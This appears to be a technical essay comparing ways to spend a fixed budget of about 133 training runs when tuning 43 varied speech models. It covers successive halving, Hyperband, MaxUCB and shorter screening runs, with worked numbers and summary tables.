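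The weakness is that no model gets a thorough search. If a fifth of the search space suits a model, three random configurations include a suitable one 49% of the time, while 18 configurations include one 98% of the time. This particular search also keeps the original grid's coarse tenfold steps and leaves out SGD.

The plan also wouldn't reliably separate models with close scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of .01, the best of three equally good runs has a standard deviation of about .0075. Two models whose true scores are .01 apart would then come out in the wrong order about 17% of the time. After screening on two classes, seven models were within .01 of the leader. The plan is good for sorting 43 models into strong, middling and weak groups, but not for identifying the best one.

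In *D2ML*, Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026) divided trials equally among a much shorter list of models. They compared two linear models and three neural networks that predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it blocks certain proteins. They tuned each model for 40 trials with the tree-structured Parzen estimator, then retrained the best neural configurations from five random starting points.

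The searches had equal numbers of trials but were not equally thorough. The simplest linear model had three hyperparameters to tune, while the largest neural search had 13. Only 5 to 14 of the 40 trials in each neural search ran to the end, because the software stopped the rest early.

Equal tuning also could not make up for small test sets. On 24 held-out molecules, the simplest linear model had the highest average rank correlation with the measurements (.624), and the linear model trained on data from all stages of testing had the lowest (−.011). Their positions reversed on 84 newly made molecules, where the simplest model had the lowest correlation (−.029) and the model trained on all stages had the highest (.349).

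Nigam and colleagues also point out a limit on any comparison of separately tuned models. Two of their networks were meant to differ in how they balanced several loss functions, but the searches also chose different architectures for them. The comparison shows which tuned network did better, but not whether the balancing caused the difference.

### Successive halving

Successive halving replaces the single cut with a series of smaller ones. After each cut, the surviving models get more configurations, and researchers rank them by their best validation score so far. With 43 models, it could work like this:

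| Round | Models | New configurations each | Runs in the round | Total runs | Configurations per model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 1 | 43 | 43 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 1 | 22 | 65 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 22 | 87 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 107 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 123 | 16 |

The two finalists get almost as many configurations as the five leaders did in the grid search. Twenty-two models get at least two configurations, compared with only five under the two-phase protocol. The ten remaining runs are enough to retrain each finalist's chosen configuration with five new seeds, so the final comparison doesn't depend on how lucky the winning run was.

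Each cut compares models that have been tried with the same number of configurations. This makes the cuts fairer than the final table, which compares a finalist tried with 16 configurations to models tried with only one.

Models just below the top benefit most, such as Whisper-tiny, the eventual winner on five classes. It placed 18th in screening, so it would survive the cut to 22. To survive the next cut, it would have to reach the top 11 with its second configuration, which would require a gain of at least .018 even if no other model improved. It gained .074 from the full grid, so this is plausible but far from certain.

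### What the guarantees require

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced successive halving in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. In the multi-armed bandit problem they studied, a gambler has a fixed number of pulls to find which of several slot machines ("arms") has the highest average payoff. Their algorithm divides the pulls equally between rounds, and each round's share equally between the surviving arms, then drops the worse half of the arms after each round. They proved that the number of pulls it needs is close to the theoretical minimum, with a gap that grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

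Unlike a slot machine's odds, a network's score changes as it trains. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore assumed only that each arm's loss eventually settles at a final value. In their experiments, an arm was one configuration and a pull was more training. The assumption also holds for the best result so far from a series of attempts, so an arm can be a model and a pull can be a trial of a new configuration, as in the plan above.

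Number the n arms from best to worst. For each arm i, let tᵢ be the number of pulls after which every arm's loss stays within a certain distance of its final value, namely half the gap between the final values of arm i and arm 1. Once both arms have had that many pulls, their order can no longer be wrong. Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving returns the best arm if the budget B satisfies

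B > 2⌈log₂ n⌉ × max over i of i(1 + tᵢ),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The rank i appears because a poor arm usually has a large gap and needs few pulls, so the algorithm can drop it while many arms are still in the running and save the long comparisons for the few close rivals.

Two speech models show how the condition can fail. On two classes, ResNet50 reached .690 in the grid search and w2v2-L-12-avd reached .717. Half the gap is .0135, so their order is guaranteed only once both models are within .0135 of these scores. After screening, w2v2-L-12-avd was still .033 below its grid-search score and ranked below ResNet50.

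Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out an example with evenly spaced final values. For n arms, successive halving needs a budget proportional to about 4n log₂ n, and equal allocation needs one proportional to n². Equal allocation therefore needs only about twice the budget for 43 arms, but about 25 times the budget for 1,000. In an experiment with 100 configurations of a support vector machine, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times as fast as equal allocation.

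The theory guarantees almost nothing with 133 runs. The original successive halving schedule for 43 models has six rounds with a sixth of the budget each, or 22 runs, which is too few to run every model once in the first round. That schedule would need at least 6 × 43 = 258 runs, and the 123-run plan avoids this only by spending more than a third of its runs on round one. Jamieson and Talwalkar also proved that successive halving can't do much worse than equal allocation, but for 43 models that guarantee also requires at least 258 runs.

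*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes the original algorithm as near-optimal when all arms are equally noisy, and proposes versions that adapt to unequal noise. The 43 speech models include tiny networks trained from random weights and large pretrained ones, so there is no reason to expect their scores to vary equally between runs.

Successive halving also requires the total budget to be set at the start, which is awkward for a laboratory that doesn't know how long it will have its machines. One solution is to run the whole procedure with a small budget and then repeat it, doubling the budget each time. Jamieson and Talwalkar calculate that this uses at most twice the budget that would have been enough. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) argues that doubling wastes information by discarding earlier results,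 and offers a method that keeps them all and can stop at any time. A laboratory that saves its training results could avoid much of that waste by reusing them.

### Good models that look poor early

Successive halving has the same first round as the two-phase protocol. On the two-class task, ten models scored at or near chance under the shared configuration, and successive halving would drop all ten before training them with a second configuration. Later rounds can't correct this because they include only the models that remain.

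Suppose that the best model after tuning works with only a fifth of all configurations and scores at chance with the rest. If the first round uses one random configuration, the model survives 20% of the time. Two configurations raise this to 36% and three to 49%. A better schedule for models as varied as these might therefore be:

- two configurations for all 43 models (86 runs),
- two more for the best 11 (22 runs),
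- five more for the best five (25 runs).

That makes exactly 133 runs. The five finalists would get nine configurations each instead of 18, but they would be much more likely to include the right models. The two initial configurations should be far apart, because a second learning rate close to the first would probably fail for the same models.

Dropping models partway through training creates a similar problem for slow learners, because a model that improves quickly and then levels off can be ahead of them at epoch 5 and behind at epoch 30. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that unless we know how fast a model's loss settles, no algorithm can rule out that a poor-looking model is the best, or confirm that the leader is.

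### Hyperband

With a fixed budget, one can train many configurations briefly or a few for longer. The better choice depends on how early the good configurations stand out, which is uncertain in advance. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) therefore runs successive halving several times, each with a different balance between the number of configurations and the training time given to each, and keeps the best result.

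In the paper's example, a configuration can train for at most 81 epochs, and each cut keeps the best third of the configurations. The most aggressive schedule trains 81 configurations for 1 epoch, then continues the best 27 to 3 epochs, the best 9 to 9 epochs, the best 3 to 27 epochs and the best one to 81 epochs. The most cautious schedule trains five configurations for all 81 epochs, which is ordinary random search. Three other schedules lie between these two.

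When Li and colleagues ran the five schedules separately on a small network for handwritten digits, the second most aggressive did best. Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to choose that schedule in advance. In a larger test on three image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, although a model-based search with early stopping beat it on one of them.

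Such speed-ups depend on how well early scores predict final ones. In Koster and Sigrist's tree-boosting comparison, Hyperband did worse than random search that trained every configuration fully.

The same trade-off applies to the speech models. A budget of 133 runs allows anything from three configurations for each of 43 models to 19 for each of seven models chosen in advance. Hyperband would try several points on this scale, but 133 runs are too few to divide five ways among 43 models. It makes more sense for a laboratory that has perhaps a thousand runs or can make many short ones.

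### Choosing the next model to tune

The schedules above fix in advance how many models remain after each round. A bandit algorithm instead chooses which model to try next after each run, using all the results so far.

The choice of which model to tune should depend on the budget, as Lu, Chiang and Sha (2019) show in *Hyper-parameter Tuning under a Budget Constraint*. They searched over 49 configurations of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet. ResNet learned more slowly but reached a lower error, so AlexNet was the better network to tune on a small budget and ResNet on a large one. Their algorithm compares partly trained networks by their predicted performance when the budget runs out. As the budget grew, it gave ResNet a larger share of the training, while Hyperband divided training about equally between the two at every budget.

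Lu and colleagues note that if the learning curves were known in advance, the best plan would be to spend the entire budget on one configuration. But identifying that configuration would require training all of them for that long, so every algorithm here is designed to get close to that result using only part of each curve.

The goal in the standard bandit problem is to earn the highest total payoff, so standard algorithms favour arms with a high average. In tuning, only the best run counts, as in the max K-armed bandit, a version of the problem with K arms in which only the highest single payoff matters. In the earlier invented example, model A has the higher average score, but model B is the one worth tuning because its best configuration scores .68 and A's scores only .62.

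Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, apply this to choosing a model and its hyperparameters together. Each arm is a type of model, and pulling it means trying one more configuration from that model's own search space. Their algorithm, MaxUCB, first tries every model once. After that it always picks the model with the highest value of

best score so far + (α ln t / n)²,

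where t counts all the runs, n counts the runs of that model, and α sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for models with few runs, and it shrinks with the square of n. It can shrink this quickly because, in the researchers' data on tabular models, most configurations scored close to the best their model could do, so a few trials were enough to reveal it.

The table counts the tasks on which each bandit algorithm, including MaxUCB, beat, tied with or lost to a combined search, which treats the choice of model as another hyperparameter. Classic UCB uses the average score instead of the best score, which MaxUCB uses.

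| Collection of tasks | Combined search by | MaxUCB: won, tied, lost | Classic UCB: won, tied, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | Random search | 186, 4, 10 | 135, 5, 60 |
| TabRepoRaw | SMAC | 24, 0, 6 | 9, 0, 21 |
| YaHPOGym | SMAC | 64, 0, 39 | 62, 0, 41 |

On TabRepoRaw, the algorithm that uses averages lost most of its comparisons, while MaxUCB won most of its own. This is good evidence for the argument about averages, although the two algorithms performed almost equally on YaHPOGym.

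### MaxUCB with 43 models

Rezaei Balef and colleagues recommend an α of .5 for scores between 0 and 1. With 43 speech models and 133 runs, that would turn MaxUCB into the equal small search. After every model has had one run, the bonus is about 3.6 for a model with one run and .9 for a model with two. This gap is far larger than any difference in UAR, so every model gets a second run before any gets a third. The same happens in the next round, so after 129 runs every model has had three. The last four runs go to the four models with the highest scores so far.

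A smaller α would concentrate the runs sooner. With α at .1, the bonus after one run is about .14, so a model that scored .500 would at first be passed over for those that scored .65 or more. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that lower values work better with small budgets, but a low value also makes it more likely that a failed model is never properly retried. Applying MaxUCB to a shortlist of about ten models would also concentrate the runs.

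Other bandit methods also have trouble with so few runs. *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (2020) introduced an earlier method, Rising Bandits, which assumes that a model's best score rises by less with each trial. In the comparison by Rezaei Balef and colleagues, it needed seven trials per model to get started, so 43 models would need 301 runs. It did better than MaxUCB by average score on YaHPOGym, where the leading model sometimes changed during tuning.

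MaxUCB's assumptions also suit tabular models better than the speech models. If a network scores at chance with most configurations and well with a few, its scores don't cluster near its best, and a few trials are a poor guide to what it can do. MaxUCB's theoretical bound gets worse in this situation and when two models are nearly equal. The algorithm also counts every run equally, although a large transformer takes far more compute to train than a small MLP.

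*In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025) presents a method meant for models that differ widely in cost and in how their scores improve, as pretrained and untrained networks do. The method keeps a probability distribution for the best score each model might still reach, draws one value from each distribution, and tunes the model with the highest draw. A model with uncertain prospects sometimes gets a high draw, so the method keeps exploring it.

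Like other adaptive searches, all of these methods lose much of their advantage when a laboratory trains many networks in parallel.

### Shorter runs in the first phase

Each first-phase run could also use less computation. Screening the 43 speech models for 30 epochs each took 1,290 epochs. The same computation would allow 258 runs of 5 epochs, or six configurations per model. Training for 30 epochs on a sixth of the data would take about as much computation as 5 epochs on all of it. The 90 tuning runs could follow as before.

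This works if the models rank in roughly the same order after 5 epochs as after 30. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues could check this without any more training, because they evaluated every model on the validation set after each epoch.

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to read the moves of a chess game and give the exact position after each one. They compared four architectures (a transformer and three newer recurrent networks called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet) at four sizes, 16 models in all. They began with 1,728 short runs, training each model for one epoch with each of 108 configurations. They then retrained one configuration per model from scratch for four epochs, with two versions of the learning-rate schedule.

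The second phase took 32 runs and 128 epochs, so the study used 1,856 epochs in all. Running every first-phase configuration for four epochs would have taken 6,912 epochs.

All 16 models went on to the second phase, so the study has a final score for every model, which two-phase comparisons usually lack. Each size has six pairs of architectures, for a total of 24 pairs. Only two pairs changed order by validation loss between the phases, both at the second-largest size, where Gated DeltaNet overtook Mamba-3 and the transformer overtook SLiCE.

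The order after one epoch was therefore a good predictor of the order after four. But the conditions were favourable, because an epoch contained about 10 million games, many of the differences were large, and every model had already been tried with 108 configurations. The result is little evidence about whether stopping after 5 of 30 epochs, with one configuration per model, would work as well.

The short runs were less dependable for choosing configurations. The winning configuration for the largest SLiCE network became unstable in the longer run, and Walker and Lyons had to use the runner-up, which had a learning rate of .0003 instead of .001. A rate that makes fast progress in one epoch can be too high for four, so carrying two or three configurations per model into the second phase is sensible.

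Settings that control the start of training are also hard to judge from short runs. In the chess study, the longest warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 20,000 updates, which was about 26% of a first-phase run but 6% of a final one. The mismatch was larger for the molecule models. Their warm-up took 8 epochs, while tuning trials lasted at most 12 epochs and final training lasted 88 to 252.

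### Fewer models, chosen in advance

Some questions don't require all 43 models. For example, to test whether pretrained speech transformers do better than image networks, researchers could choose seven of each before seeing any scores and give every model nine runs, such as three learning rates with three seeds each. This takes 126 runs in total.

For a claim about a family, the number of models matters more than the number of runs per model. Suppose the tuned scores within each family have a standard deviation of .02. With seven models per family, the difference between the two family averages has a standard error of .011. With three models per family and 22 runs per model (132 runs in total), the standard error would be .016, even if each model's score were known exactly.

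The chess study tried 108 configurations for each of its few models, so the transformer is unlikely to have lost at the two smallest sizes for lack of tuning. But the study included only one transformer architecture, so the result is better evidence about that design than about transformers in general.

The table rates each plan for three purposes, assuming 43 varied models and the computation of about 133 runs.

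| Plan | Finding one good model | Ranking all the models | Testing a claim about a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, then 18 configurations for five leaders (133 runs) | Good if the best model trains well under the shared configuration | Poor, since 38 models have one run | Poor, since only leaders are tuned |
| Three configurations for every model (129 runs) | Fair, but the winner is not finely tuned | Best of these plans, except among close scores | Good if the three settings suit both families |
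| Successive halving (123 runs, plus 10 to retrain the finalists) | Good, especially with two configurations in the first round | Poor below the last few survivors | Poor, since a whole family can drop out early |
| MaxUCB on a shortlist of about ten (up to 133 runs) | Good if runs can follow one another | Poor, since models get unequal numbers of runs | Poor, for the same reason |
| Six short runs for every model, then 90 tuning runs (same number of epochs) | Very good if early scores predict later ones | Fair, but only for short training | Risky if one family learns more slowly |
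| Nine runs for each of 14 models from two families (126 runs) | Poor, since it leaves out 29 models | Impossible | Best of these plans |
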